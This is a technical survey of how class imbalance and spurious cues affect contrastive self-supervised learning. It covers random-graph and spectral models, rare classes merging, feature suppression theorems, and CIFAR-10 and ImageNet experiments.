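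$$w_{12}=\frac{0.4\,\pi_2}{0.8\,\pi_1+0.4\,\pi_2}$$

With three equal groups, this share is 0.4/1.2, or 0.33. If group 1 shrinks to 1/64 of the data and the other two stay equal, the share rises to 0.94. If group 1 is cars and group 2 is trucks, a car is still twice as likely to have an edge to another given car as to a given truck, but there are now about 31 trucks for every car.

| Group 1's share of the data | Attraction going to group 2, cross-group connectivity 0.4 | Attraction going to group 2, cross-group connectivity 0.1 |
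|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 1/8 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 1/16 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| 1/64 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

Over the same range, at a connectivity of 0.4, the share of group 2's attraction that goes to group 1 falls from 0.33 to 0.02. The common group is therefore pulled only weakly toward the rare one, which moves more.

Maity and colleagues simulated a graph with three groups, in which the only edges between groups joined groups 1 and 2, and minimised the loss by gradient descent. As they shrank group 1 from 64 nodes to 16 and then to 4, the average cosine similarity between groups 1 and 2 rose from 0.52 to 0.70 and then to 0.83, while the similarity between groups 2 and 3 fell from −0.87 to −1. Within each group the representations were almost identical, as the theorem predicts, even though these graphs were small.

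They also solved the group-level objective directly. With a connectivity of 0.4 between groups 1 and 2, the two groups' representations became identical once group 1 made up less than 1/64 of the data. With a connectivity of 0.1, the representations remained distinct even when group 1 was that rare.

Group 1's own attraction cannot fully explain this difference. As group 1 vanishes, the share going to group 2 approaches 1 for any connectivity above zero. Group 2's attraction to group 1 also matters, because group 2 has so many more members. Suppose that group 1 is vanishingly small, τ is 1, and groups 2 and 3 point in opposite directions. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero then gives an equation for c, the cosine similarity between groups 1 and 2:

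$$1+\frac{\alpha_{12}}{\alpha_{22}}=\tanh c+\frac{\sinh c}{\cosh 1}$$

The left side is the pull between the groups, where the 1 comes from group 1 and the ratio from group 2. The right side is the push that keeps them apart. When within-group connectivity is 0.8, c is 0.98 if cross-group connectivity is 0.4 and 0.72 if it is 0.1. The values depend on the temperature, but weaker cross-group connectivity leaves a wider gap between the groups.

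The edges between classes are the weakest part of the model. SimCLR makes each positive pair from a single photograph, so it never pairs a car with a truck. The edges represent an indirect effect. If augmentation produces nearly identical views of a car and a truck, the encoder has to give those views similar representations. The theory does not predict how often this happens. It also describes an optimum with unlimited data, which a real network may not reach. In CIFAR-10, for example, rare cars still kept 78% of the distance from trucks that they had when the classes were balanced.

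### Rare classes can also merge with each other

In *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets*, Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues (2026) made the opposite assumption about positive pairs, that both members always belong to the same class. They also allowed the encoder to place examples freely, provided that the number of dimensions in the representation is at least the number of classes minus one. Their proofs cover InfoNCE and a broad family of similar losses.

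At the optimum, all examples of a class again share one representation, but class imbalance changes the angles between classes. Three balanced classes form an equilateral triangle, with a cosine similarity of −0.5 between each pair. If one class makes up half the data and the other two a quarter each, the similarity between the common class and each rare class falls to −0.63, and the similarity between the two rare classes rises to −0.21. These figures are for negatives drawn at random from the whole dataset.

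*Targeted Supervised Contrastive Learning for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2021) gives the intuition that, in supervised contrastive learning, imbalanced data puts more weight on separating common classes from rare ones than on separating rare classes from each other. In a dataset split 90%, 5% and 5%, a randomly drawn pair combines the common class with a particular rare class 9% of the time, but combines the two rare classes only 0.5% of the time.

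In extreme cases the rare classes merge completely. Nguyen and colleagues proved this for datasets with one common class and two or more equally rare ones. If the common class makes up at least 92.92% of the data, the optimum for InfoNCE puts every rare class at the same point, directly opposite the common class. No classifier could then use the representations to tell the rare classes apart. This threshold is sufficient but not necessary. When they trained an encoder on 2,700 images of one CIFAR-10 class (90%) and 150 each of two others (5% each), the representations of the two rare classes had a cosine similarity of more than 0.999.

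That experiment is only partial evidence about self-supervised learning, because its loss, like SupCon's, used class labels to choose the positives. The threshold is also for a temperature (τ) of 1. If the similarities in the paper's formula are divided by τ, the threshold for three classes and a very large number of negatives is about 90% at τ = 1 and 98.6% at τ = 0.5. At τ = 0.1, each rare class would have to make up less than a billionth of the data to reach the threshold. A low temperature penalises close negatives so heavily that even very few comparisons between examples from different rare classes keep those classes apart at the optimum.

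The merging of rare classes also depends on negative similarities. If the encoder outputs only non-negative numbers, for example because its last layer sets negative values to zero, similarities cannot be negative. Nguyen and colleagues proved that the optimum then places all classes at right angles to each other, however imbalanced the data, as long as there are at least as many dimensions as classes.

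This theory does not account for how similar classes look, so two equally rare classes merge as readily if they are cars and frogs as if they are cars and buses. In the random-graph model, however, a rare class approaches whichever common class shares edges with it. Which result is more relevant depends on how often augmentation makes different classes look alike and how many classes are common. The merging theorem allows only one common class, so it does not cover the dataset with 50 cars and nine full-sized classes.

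### How training favours frequent features

*Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) analyzes how the weights of a simplified one-layer Transformer change during training, which an analysis of the optimum alone would not show.

Their data follow a sparse-coding model, in which each input is a mixture of a few features from a large dictionary. An input consists of several tokens, which could be patches of an image, and each token has the form

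$$x=Mz+\xi$$

The columns of M are d orthogonal feature directions. The entries of the vector z are the strengths of these features, and most are zero. The random noise ξ can be larger than the signal. Two inputs form a positive pair if they contain the same features with the same signs, though their noise differs. The two inputs in a negative pair have independent features.

The model has no classes, so imbalance means that some features occur more often than others. The probability that feature j is present is proportional to a number ε_j. A feature that occurs only in a rare class would be rare in this sense, but a rare class may also have common features.

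The network has one attention layer, which mixes the tokens, followed by a layer of m neurons. Each neuron has a weight vector and responds only when its input aligns closely enough with that vector. The training loss is InfoNCE with a penalty on large weights. Liao and colleagues divided training into three stages.

In stage 1, each neuron's weights grow along the feature directions and shrink, relative to them, in all other directions. This happens because the two members of a positive pair share features but not noise. At each step, the component of a neuron's weights along feature j grows by at least about the factor

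$$1-\eta\lambda+\varepsilon_j\,\frac{\eta\,C\log\log d}{d}$$

where η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the weight penalty and C is a constant. Frequent features therefore grow faster, and the difference compounds. For example, if a common feature grows by 0.2% per step and a feature half as frequent by 0.1%, the first grows 7.4-fold in 1,000 steps and the second 2.7-fold.

In stage 2, some neurons specialise. The random starting weights of a "lucky" neuron have a large component along one feature and small components along the others. Training strengthens the large component until it dominates the neuron. Other neurons start with notable components along several features and learn a mixture of them.

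In stage 3, the average training loss becomes small and each neuron settles on a set of features. Write R for the frequency of the most common feature divided by that of the rarest. Apart from constant factors, Theorem 3.1 of the paper guarantees that

- the strength of feature j in a neuron that has learned it is at most τε_j/ε_max, where ε_max belongs to the most common feature;
- each feature has at least m·d^(−R²) neurons that specialise in it alone;
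- each neuron learns at most d^(1−1/R²) features.

For example, with 100 features and a million neurons, and with the constants left out, the last two guarantees are as follows.

| R | Specialised neurons per feature, at least | Features per neuron, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 1,300 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 32 | 13 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 32 |

Liao and colleagues conclude that imbalance reduces the number of specialised neurons and makes neurons mix more features. The theorem alone does not prove this, because both bounds are one-sided. The guaranteed minimum can fall from 10,000 to 32 while the actual number stays at 10,000, and the maximum number of features per neuron can rise while most neurons still learn only one. In the example, the minimum guarantees nothing at R = 2, because it is already below one neuron. At R = 100, which is common in benchmarks, it would be a million divided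 by 100^10,000.

Part of the fall in the minimum comes from how the paper defines lucky neurons. As R grows, a neuron must start with a larger component along one feature and smaller components along the rest to count as lucky. Fewer neurons then qualify even if the starting weights are unchanged, and a neuron that doesn't qualify may still specialise. Both bounds depend only on R and are the same for every feature, so they do not show that rare features get fewer specialised neurons than common ones.

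The result on strength also doesn't clearly separate common features from rare ones. Both bounds on strength are proportional to a feature's frequency, but the lower bound is so far below the upper bound that the ranges for common and rare features overlap almost entirely. The growth rates in stage 1 are firmer evidence because the proof limits them from above as well as below.

Liao and colleagues addressed the gap with simulations, directly counting the neurons that aligned with the rare feature. They generated data from the sparse-coding model, varied the feature's frequency, and repeated each setting 100 times. As the feature became more frequent, more neurons aligned with it and the best alignment improved. In a related test, the error of a linear model trained on the representations also fell.

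They also examined 24 neurons trained on five common and four rare features. They give seven examples of specialised neurons, all of which had learned a common feature. In their examples, rare features appear only in neurons that mix several features. These results support the paper's interpretation, but only for data that fit its assumptions, including that features are independent.

A linear probe can still use a weakly represented feature by giving it a large weight, if the noise in that direction is even weaker. Cosine similarity does not reweight features, so a rare feature may barely affect the distance between two classes even when a probe can use it.

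### What common classes can teach about a rare one

If a feature's frequency matters more than a class's frequency, an encoder might learn the features it needs for a rare class from common ones. In a paper that first appeared in 2021, Liu and colleagues proved that this can happen in an example with three classes.

The inputs have d dimensions, of which only two directions at right angles, e₁ and e₂, carry information about the class:

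$$\begin{aligned}\text{class 1 (common):}\quad & x=e_1-q\,s\,e_2+\text{noise}\\ \text{class 2 (common):}\quad & x=-e_1-q\,s\,e_2+\text{noise}\\ \text{class 3 (rare):}\quad & x=e_2+\text{noise}\end{aligned}$$

For each example, a coin toss sets q to 0 or 1. The number s is d^(1/5), where d is the number of dimensions. The noise in each dimension has a standard deviation of 1/s, and the rare class has at most s examples. With 100,000 dimensions, that limit is 10 examples.

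The two common classes differ along the direction e₁. They also vary along e₂, but in the same way, so e₂ doesn't help distinguish them from each other, though it does identify the rare class. This is like a dataset of cats and dogs in which coat length varies equally in both, plus a few pictures of a third animal with an unusual coat.

The self-supervised method in the theorem learns a matrix W by minimising

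$$-\mathbb{E}\big[(W(x+\xi))\cdot(W(x+\xi'))\big]+\tfrac12\lVert W^{\top}W\rVert_F^2$$

Here ξ and ξ′ are independent random changes to the same input, which serve as augmentations, and the last term penalises large weights. Minimising this loss finds the directions in which the inputs have the largest mean square. In the example with 100,000 dimensions, the common classes have a mean square of about 50 along e₂, 1 along e₁ and 0.01 in every other direction. The method therefore learns both useful directions, and would do so even without examples of the rare class.

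The supervised method trains a two-layer linear network, choosing the smallest weights that classify every training example correctly by a fixed margin. The network learns e₁ to separate the common classes. For the rare class, it memorises the noise in the training examples, because this takes smaller weights than learning e₂. The noise in each example has a length of about 32, compared with 1 for the signal, so weights of length about 0.1 can fit the noise of ten examples, while using e₂ would take weights of length about 1. Memorising this noise does not help the network classify new images.

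Theorem 3.1 of Liu and colleagues quantifies this for encoders with at least three output dimensions. With high probability, the squared components of the supervised features along e₂ sum to at most a constant times d^(−1/10). The self-supervised features contain all of e₂ except for a part of order d^(−1/5). Both quantities shrink slowly as d grows. If the constants are 1, they are 0.32 and 0.1 in 100,000 dimensions. The theorem therefore describes a tendency in very high dimensions and does not give a precise prediction for a particular dataset.

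The result also depends on how strongly the common classes vary along e₂. An encoder with m output dimensions keeps only the m directions with the largest mean square. If lighting, background and other irrelevant properties varied more than e₂ and filled all m dimensions, self-supervised training would miss e₂ as well. The theorem does not directly cover SimCLR, because it assumes a linear encoder and a loss that, like SimSiam's, has no negative pairs. However, the paper's SimCLR experiment on altered CIFAR-10 images supports the same conclusion.

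### Why these results are compatible

Liu and colleagues compared self-supervised with supervised training on the same imbalanced data. In their theorem, self-supervised training keeps a direction that supervised training loses. Maity and colleagues compared imbalanced with balanced data within self-supervised training. Contrastive learning can be more robust than supervised learning and still represent a rare class worse than it would if trained on balanced data.

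The three-class theorem is about whether the representations contain a useful direction, while the random-graph theorem is about how far apart the groups lie. That distance can shrink even if the representations still contain the useful direction.

The three-class result also does not conflict with the training dynamics described by Liao and colleagues. Although class 3 is rare, half of all the common examples have a large component along e₂, the direction that identifies it, so e₂ is a frequent feature in the terms of the sparse-coding model. Common examples would not help the model learn a feature that occurs only in the rare class.

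This suggests that the encoder learns wheels and windows well even when cars are rare, because trucks have them too. Those features help to tell cars from frogs, but they also make some views of cars and trucks look alike, which pulls cars towards trucks in the random-graph model. The encoder is slow to learn the features that only cars have.

Classes that share a feature could move closer together when their own features are weak, although shared features of this kind fall outside the independence that Liao and colleagues assume. Suppose that cars and trucks share a vehicle feature of strength 1 and each also has its own feature of strength 1, with all three features at right angles. Their cosine similarity is 0.5. If the feature specific to cars falls to a strength of 0.1, the similarity rises to 0.70. A linear probe could still separate the two classes easily, because cars lack the strong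 feature specific to trucks. If buses were as rare as cars and their own feature also had a strength of 0.1, cars and buses would have a similarity of 0.99, and a probe could separate them only by their two weak features.

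## What theory says about spurious cues

Whether a feature of an unlabelled image is spurious depends on the task. *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with Colorful-Moving-MNIST, a dataset in which each image shows a handwritten digit in front of a randomly chosen photograph of an object. Contrastive encoders mainly represent the object and leave out the digit, which is a failure for reading digits but not for naming objects. An augmentation that hid the background would help with reading digits but make the encoder useless for naming objects. Photographs of faces pose the same difficulty, because people may want to classify them by age, gender or ethnicity. On FairFace, which has labels for all three, contrastive encoders represented mainly ethnicity and captured only part of the information about age and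 gender.

According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), researchers have no agreed formal definition of a shortcut, the usual name for a cue that a network wrongly relies on. The paper's own definition, which comes from supervised learning, compares two features on examples where they disagree. The first feature is a shortcut relative to the second if the network wrongly follows it on those examples. Applying this definition requires the right answer for each example, which contrastive training does not have. Theorists of contrastive learning therefore study which features an encoder represents and how strongly, and consider the task afterwards.

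### Encoding, dominance and suppression

An encoder that represents backgrounds may still be useful for telling birds apart. If the representations also contain the kind of bird, a linear probe can learn to ignore the background. The representations are harder to use when the background accounts for most of the distance between images, because an image's nearest neighbours may then share its background but show a different kind of bird. Feature suppression is worse because the encoder fails to represent the kind of bird, so no probe can recover it.

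*BiasFlow* (2026) measures dominance as the share of total variance that lies along the direction of the cue:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(z\cdot w)}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{total}}(z)}$$

Here z is a representation and w is a unit vector in the cue's direction.

In the paper's experiments on CelebA, training with a penalty on this share also removed information about the class. Markosyan, Khachatrian and colleagues found that several pretrained encoders entangle the cue in Waterbirds with other features, which makes it hard to remove even when the cue is known exactly.

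### A model with four groups

In 2024, Hamidieh and colleagues used a small model to explain how a cue comes to dominate. The model has two classes and two cue values, which make four groups of equal size. The corresponding groups in Waterbirds are waterbirds on water, landbirds on water, waterbirds on land and landbirds on land.

The model is based on the augmentation graph. Its nodes are altered copies of images, and *Consistency of augmentation graph and network approximability in contrastive learning* (2025) describes the weight of an edge as the likelihood that two copies come from the same original image. Four weights describe the edges within and between groups:

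- r joins copies that share both cue and class
- a joins copies that share only the cue
- b joins copies that share only the class
- c joins copies that share neither.

As in the random-graph model of rare classes, links between different classes represent images that look alike after augmentation. *How does Labeling Error Impact Contrastive Learning?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog photograph whose random crops look like pictures of a dog, a ship, fog and a blanket. Similarly, crops from pictures of a waterbird and a landbird on the same lake may both contain little except water. Such overlaps increase a.

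With the groups in the order given above, the weights form the matrix

$$A=\begin{pmatrix} r&a&b&c\\ a&r&c&b\\ b&c&r&a\\ c&b&a&r\end{pmatrix}$$

Hamidieh and colleagues analysed the spectral contrastive loss, which theorists often use instead of InfoNCE because they can solve it exactly:

$$L(f)=-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\cdot f(x^{+})\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)\cdot f(x^{-}))^{2}\big]$$

The first average is over positive pairs and the second over randomly drawn pairs. Suppose the encoder can place each group anywhere, and write its four representations as the rows of a matrix F. Apart from a constant and a common scale, the loss is then the squared difference between A and FFᵀ:

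$$\lVert A-FF^{\top}\rVert_F^2=\lVert A\rVert_F^2-2\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,f_i\cdot f_j+\sum_{i,j}(f_i\cdot f_j)^2$$

The middle term rewards similarity between strongly linked groups, and the last term penalises similarity in general. A standard result in linear algebra is that the best F consists of the eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

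One eigenvector of this matrix is (1, 1, −1, −1), which is positive for both groups on water and negative for both on land. Multiplying the first row of A by this vector gives r + a − b − c, and the other rows give the same number with the sign of their entry in the vector, so that number is the eigenvalue. The table gives all four eigenvalues for r = 0.50, a = 0.25, b = 0.11 and c = 0.08.

| What the direction distinguishes | Eigenvalue | Value | Size of the coordinate |
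|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the same for every group) | r + a + b + c | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Cue: water or land | r + a − b − c | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Class: waterbird or landbird | r + b − a − c | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Whether bird and background match | r + c − a − b | 0.22 | 0.47 |

The cue coordinate is therefore about ±0.75, and the class coordinate about ±0.53. The two eigenvalues differ by 2(a − b), so the cue has the larger coordinate whenever a is greater than b. In the example, the background is the more reliable way to match copies, because 80% of the edge weight joins copies with the same background and 65% joins copies with the same kind of bird.

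The number of output dimensions determines whether the cue suppresses the class or only dominates it. An encoder with two dimensions represents the constant direction and the cue, but not the class. With three dimensions it also represents the class, but the cue accounts for two thirds of the variance. The representation of a waterbird on water then has a cosine similarity of 0.69 with that of a landbird on water, but only 0.37 with that of a waterbird on land. A linear probe trained on all four groups could still separate the two kinds of bird perfectly.

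### Why equal group sizes do not help

The four groups in the model are the same size, so the background gives no information about the kind of bird. The background still dominates the representation because its coordinate depends on which images look alike after augmentation, and balancing the groups does not change that. Hamidieh and colleagues also found in experiments that resampling the training data to balance the groups did not solve the problem.

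If cue and class are correlated so that 95% of each class has the matching background, as in Waterbirds, and the weights between individual images stay the same, the strongest direction after the constant one has waterbirds on water at one end and landbirds on land at the other. Its eigenvalue is 0.71 when the eigenvalues are scaled so that the constant direction has an eigenvalue of 1. On the same scale, the eigenvalues in the balanced data are 0.60 for the cue and 0.30 for the class.

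A waterbird on land falls on the landbirds' side of this direction, about 55% as far from the middle as a typical landbird. It would fall in the middle if a and b were equal, and on the waterbirds' side if b were larger. The correlation merges cue and class into one strong direction, and the augmentation overlaps determine whether that direction follows the cue or the class when the two conflict. The direction that could correct the error has an eigenvalue of only 0.05, so an encoder with few spare dimensions is likely to lose it.

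How much this matters depends on the tasks the encoder is later used for. In *Sharp Regret Bounds and a Task-Covariance Correction for Spectral Representation Learning*, Tang, Tan and Han (2026) derived an exact formula for the average benefit to a linear probe. Each feature the encoder keeps contributes its view strength, a measure of how strongly two copies of an image agree on it, multiplied by its weight in the tasks. View strength is the square of the rescaled eigenvalue. In the balanced example, it is 0.36 for the background and 0.09 for the kind of bird. If the encoder has room for only one, keeping the background is better unless future tasks weight the kind of bird more than four times as heavily as the background.

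Tang and colleagues also proved a limit on any method that ignores the tasks, however good its contrastive loss. Suppose the encoder can keep at most half of the equally strong features, and the tasks may weight some features up to three times as heavily as others. Then every representation chosen without information about the tasks loses at least two thirds of the best possible benefit on some set of tasks.

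### Measuring the overlaps

The model predicts that the cue will dominate if groups that share only the cue overlap more than groups that share only the class. Because computing the overlap exactly would require the probability of every possible altered copy, Hamidieh and colleagues estimated it from the errors of a classifier.

To apply this method to two groups, one augments images from both and trains a classifier to tell which group each augmented image came from. If augmentation often makes the two groups look alike, the classifier makes many errors, so a high error rate indicates high connectivity. If the groups were the same size and overlapped completely, the classifier could only guess and would be wrong half the time.

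On CelebA, the measured connectivity was 10.4 between groups that shared only the cue (gender) and 3.7 between groups that shared only the class (hair colour). On Waterbirds, the values were 25.3 and 11.2, meaning that landbirds and waterbirds against the same background were harder to tell apart than different backgrounds behind the same kind of bird. The ratio for Waterbirds is about 2.3, the same as the ratio of a to b in the worked example.

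These measurements support the model's main assumption on both datasets. However, the classifier used CLIP features, and because CLIP learned from captions, it may be better at recognising features that people tend to mention. The values measure how much the groups overlap in CLIP's features, and an encoder trained from random weights might have difficulty separating a different pair of groups.

### When an easy feature suppresses a useful one

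Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, proved that an irrelevant feature can remove the class from the representations altogether. Each input in their model is

$$x=y\,\phi_1v_1+y_{\text{sub}}\,\phi_2v_2+\rho\,\phi_kv_k+\xi$$

The vectors v₁, v₂, … are orthogonal feature directions, and the numbers φ are their strengths. In the paper's example, y is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and y_sub distinguishes fluffy animals from the rest. Each input also has one irrelevant feature, such as a background, with a random direction from v₃ to v_K and a random sign ρ. Augmentation replaces only the noise ξ. All combinations are equally common, so no background is correlated with dogs or cats.

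The encoder is linear, with a weight matrix W, a bias and p outputs, and it minimises the spectral contrastive loss. Theorem 5.1 ranks the features by their variance across the dataset. The class has variance φ₁², fluffiness has φ₂², and each background has φ_k²/(K − 2) because it appears in one of every K − 2 images. The ranking also includes an entry of 1 for the constant direction. If p is at most K and the class is not among the p largest entries, the solution with the smallest weights maps the class direction v₁ to zero (Wv₁ = 0).

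For example, suppose K is 5, with strengths of 0.8 for the class, 1 for fluffiness and 1.5 for each of three backgrounds. The entries are 1 for the constant, 1 for fluffiness, 0.75 for each background and 0.64 for the class. An encoder with five outputs represents everything except whether the animal is a dog or a cat. With a sixth output, it could also represent the class.

Xue and colleagues checked this by training linear models with gradient descent while varying the strength of one background. The weights became less aligned with the class once the background's variance exceeded that of the class. When the two variances were equal, the models only sometimes learned the class.

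They also tested neural networks on RandBit data, which add a channel of random bits to each image. The bits make it easier to tell images apart but have nothing to do with the class. With one random bit added to CIFAR-100, widening the network raised linear-probe accuracy on its 20 broad classes from 23.5% to 57.4%, and on its 100 narrower classes from 11.7% to 38.5%. This agrees with the theorem, since a wider network has a larger embedding. But the wider network also has more weights, which could explain part of the gain.

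### Imperfect augmentation

A larger embedding does not always help. Theorem 5.4 of Xue and colleagues covers datasets with so many possible irrelevant features that each training image is likely to have a unique one. For instance, if 1,000 images each have one of 100 million equally likely backgrounds, the chance that any two share a background is about 0.5%. The theorem also assumes that augmentation slightly changes the class feature but leaves the background intact. Under these conditions, the solution with the smallest weights does not encode the class feature, whatever the embedding size.

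The background identifies each image and is identical in both copies, so it is ideal for matching them. The class feature differs slightly between the copies, so any weight on it makes a positive pair less similar. Colorful-Moving-MNIST roughly fits this description if the augmentations do not distort colour. In the paper's tests on handwritten digits, a larger embedding helped little when the extra channel contained 15 random bits (32,768 possible values).

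An augmentation that disrupts the irrelevant feature removes this advantage. *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (2021) used a different theoretical model and found that augmentation works by breaking correlations between the spurious features of the two copies. The network learned mainly spurious noise without augmentation. When cropping was the only augmentation, it learned some meaningful features but kept a dense mixture of colour features.

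One theoretical result is more encouraging for image–text training, where each positive pair is an image and a caption. Sun, Zhang and colleagues proved that training on partly mismatched pairs can amplify features that truly belong to both the image and the caption and suppress spurious ones, meaning features that accompany a pair by mistake. If captions regularly mention the water behind a bird, water counts as a shared feature, and training would presumably amplify it.

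The choice of training data can have a similar effect. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) found that the usual way of building a corpus determined which attribute an audio encoder suppressed. Changing the structure of the corpus helped, but adding data that explicitly described the attribute did not.

### Does training have to choose the simple solution?

The suppression theorems apply to the solution with the smallest weights. Xue and colleagues proved that, under the conditions of Theorem 5.1, another solution with an equally low loss does represent the class. Both can exist because the inputs have far more dimensions than there are training examples, so many different weight matrices give the same outputs on the training data but different outputs on new images. The loss alone cannot explain why training ends at one of them.

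The paper attributes the choice to gradient descent's tendency to find simple solutions. The simulations are consistent with this, but the paper does not prove that gradient descent always reaches the smallest weights. Its loss is a form of matrix factorisation, and researchers still disagree about which solutions gradient descent favours in such problems.

In a related experiment with supervised contrastive learning, Xue and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 using only labels for the 20 broad classes. A linear probe for the 100 narrower classes became more accurate for about 200 epochs (passes through the data) and then much less accurate, while accuracy on the broad classes did not fall. The network had learned distinctions that its labels did not require and later lost them. Self-supervised training has a different objective, so this experiment shows only that longer training can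 discard useful features.

More data may change which solution counts as simple. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat supervised learning as compression, in which a complex feature is worth using only if it shortens the description of the data by more than the length of its own description. As the dataset grows, a network can therefore move from a simple spurious cue to a complex core feature. It can also move to a complex cue that is unreliable on other data, in which case less training data would have been safer.

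Li and colleagues offer another explanation, in which training gets stuck before it reaches the lowest loss. Suppose the best possible representation with 50 numbers has to leave out some information about the input. Adding 78 zeros to each vector turns it into a 128-number representation with the same similarities and the same loss. The gradient for each vector is a weighted combination of the other vectors, so it is also zero in the new positions, and gradient descent leaves them unused.

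The lowest possible InfoNCE loss also hardly changes beyond about 200 dimensions, so a representation that omits information can have a loss very close to the minimum. Li and colleagues argue that this makes such a representation hard for training to escape. Their proof does not establish that training gets stuck there, because the point may be a saddle point rather than a local minimum, and small random changes can move training away from a saddle point. The proof also assumes that every small change to the 50-number solution raises the loss, which cannot be exactly true because rotating all the vectors together leaves the loss unchanged. The gradient is still zero without this assumption.

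The two explanations predict different effects of better optimisation. If training is stuck above the minimum loss, a better optimiser could lower the loss and recover the missing feature. If suppression occurs at the minimum, the loss cannot go lower, and recovering the feature requires changing the augmentations, the embedding or the objective.

### The spectral signature

In the four-group model, the eigenvalues also determine which features the encoder learns first. At the start of training, the representations are close to zero and the squared term in the loss is negligible, so each direction grows exponentially at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. In the worked example, the cue's eigenvalue is twice that of the class, so by the time the cue coordinate has grown 100-fold, the class coordinate has grown only 10-fold. The class coordinate can catch up later if training continues and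 the encoder has enough dimensions.

*Dynamics Over Landscape* (2025) derives a similar approximation for a more general contrastive loss. In this approximation, the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of one matrix control when features begin to separate. *Whence the Voice?* (2026) proves a related result for videos with two sound sources. The source whose sound and image are more similar at the start of training suppresses learning about the other. A thresholding step in that method makes the effect stronger than in ordinary contrastive learning.

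*Mitigating Spurious Features in Contrastive Learning with Spectral Regularization* (Ghanooni, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025) identified early reliance on the directions with the largest singular values as a sign that spurious features are harming the representations. A related workshop paper, *Spectral Dynamics of Contrastive Learning with Spurious Features* (Ghanooni, Wagner and colleagues), reported theoretical and experimental evidence that spurious features tend to dominate these directions early in training, which leads to collapsed or low-rank representations. Both papers propose flattening the spectrum of singular values.

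Two earlier studies found patterns that fit this account. *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling* (2023) observed that self-supervised encoders learn examples at different speeds depending on whether cue and class agree or conflict. *Self supervised Debiasing Using Low Rank Regularization* (2024) found that spuriously correlated attributes push networks towards representations with lower effective rank.

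However, a dominant direction can represent the class rather than a spurious cue. In the four-group model, exchanging the values of a and b leaves the eigenvalues unchanged but gives the class the larger coordinate and the cue the smaller one. Flattening the spectrum would then make the cue more prominent.

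## Experiments that make classes rare

To test the theory about rare classes, researchers remove images of chosen classes before training. This also makes the dataset smaller, which can lower accuracy by itself.

### Comparing datasets of equal size

In 2021, Liu and colleagues dealt with this problem by comparing each imbalanced dataset with a balanced one of the same size. They made versions of CIFAR-10 with imbalance ratios of 10 (20,431 images) and 100 (12,406 images), and versions of ImageNet with ratios of about 250 (115,846 images) and 400 (80,218 images). They also shrank each version to as little as one eighth of its size. They trained supervised networks and two self-supervised methods, SimSiam and MoCo v2, on these datasets.

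They tested each encoder by training a linear probe on the full, balanced training set of CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. This gave the probe plenty of labelled images of every class, so imbalance could lower its accuracy only through the encoder. The table gives top-1 accuracy on ImageNet at an imbalance ratio of about 250.

| Images used to train the encoder | MoCo v2, balanced | MoCo v2, imbalanced | Supervised, balanced | Supervised, imbalanced |
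|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116,000 | 50.4% | 49.5% | 54.3% | 52.9% |
| 87,000 | 43.5% | 43.2% | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| 58,000 | 40.9% | 39.5% | 46.1% | 44.0% |
| 29,000 | 37.0% | 36.6% | 40.5% | 37.3% |
| 14,000 | 30.8% | 30.5% | 26.3% | 24.9% |

Imbalance lowered MoCo v2's accuracy by 0.3 to 1.4 points and the supervised network's by 1.4 to 3.2. Dataset size had a much larger effect. Shrinking a balanced dataset from 116,000 images to 14,000 lowered MoCo v2's accuracy by 19.6 points.

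Imbalance seems to reduce accuracy more at a ratio of 400. The datasets with that ratio differ in size from the balanced ones, but linear interpolation between the balanced scores in the table gives a rough estimate of the accuracy on balanced data of the same size. By that estimate, imbalance lowered MoCo v2's accuracy by 1 to 3 points and the supervised network's by 4 to 6. The smallest differences mean little, because the paper does not measure how much accuracy varies between training runs on the same data.

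Liu and colleagues compared SimSiam on imbalanced subsets of CIFAR-10 and balanced subsets of the same size. When five classes kept 5,000 images each and the other five became rare, accuracy was 84.3%, against 85.8% for balanced data. When class sizes declined exponentially until the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest, accuracy was 81.4%, against 82.0%. Both scores are lower in the second comparison, probably because its datasets had only about half as many images.

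In the first comparison they also measured how much higher the training loss was on new images than on the training images, which is a sign of memorisation. The difference was 0.035 for the common classes, about the same as after balanced training. It was 0.081 for the rare classes, so the encoder had learned less from them that carried over to new images. The 1.5-point fall in average accuracy does not show this difference between classes.

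Imbalance made almost no difference to the self-supervised ImageNet encoders when they were fine-tuned to recognise kinds of birds, cars, aircraft and pets. MoCo v2 averaged 80.3% after imbalanced training and 80.2% after balanced training. Another table in the paper swaps these two numbers, so the difference is best treated as zero. SimSiam averaged 80.6% and 80.7% respectively, while the supervised network fell from 76.6% to 75.5% with imbalance. This is weak evidence about rare classes, because the new tasks have their own classes and fine-tuning changes the encoder.

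### Learning a rare class from common images

To test their explanation, that the encoder learns features of rare classes from common ones, Liu and colleagues built images out of two halves.

Five common classes had 5,000 images each. The left half of each of these images showed the object that determined its class, and the right half came from a random CIFAR-10 image. Five rare classes had 10 images each, with a blank left half and the object on the right. The right halves therefore did not help distinguish the common classes, but features learned from them could help with the rare ones.

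After training SimCLR and a supervised network on these images, they trained a probe on each, using 25,000 balanced images of the five rare classes. The probe reached 70.1% with SimCLR and 44.3% with the supervised network, where chance is 20%. A supervised network trained on the 50 rare images alone reached 36.5%, about the same as a network with random weights. Heat maps showed that SimCLR responded to both halves of the common images, while the supervised network responded mostly to the left half, which is consistent with these scores.

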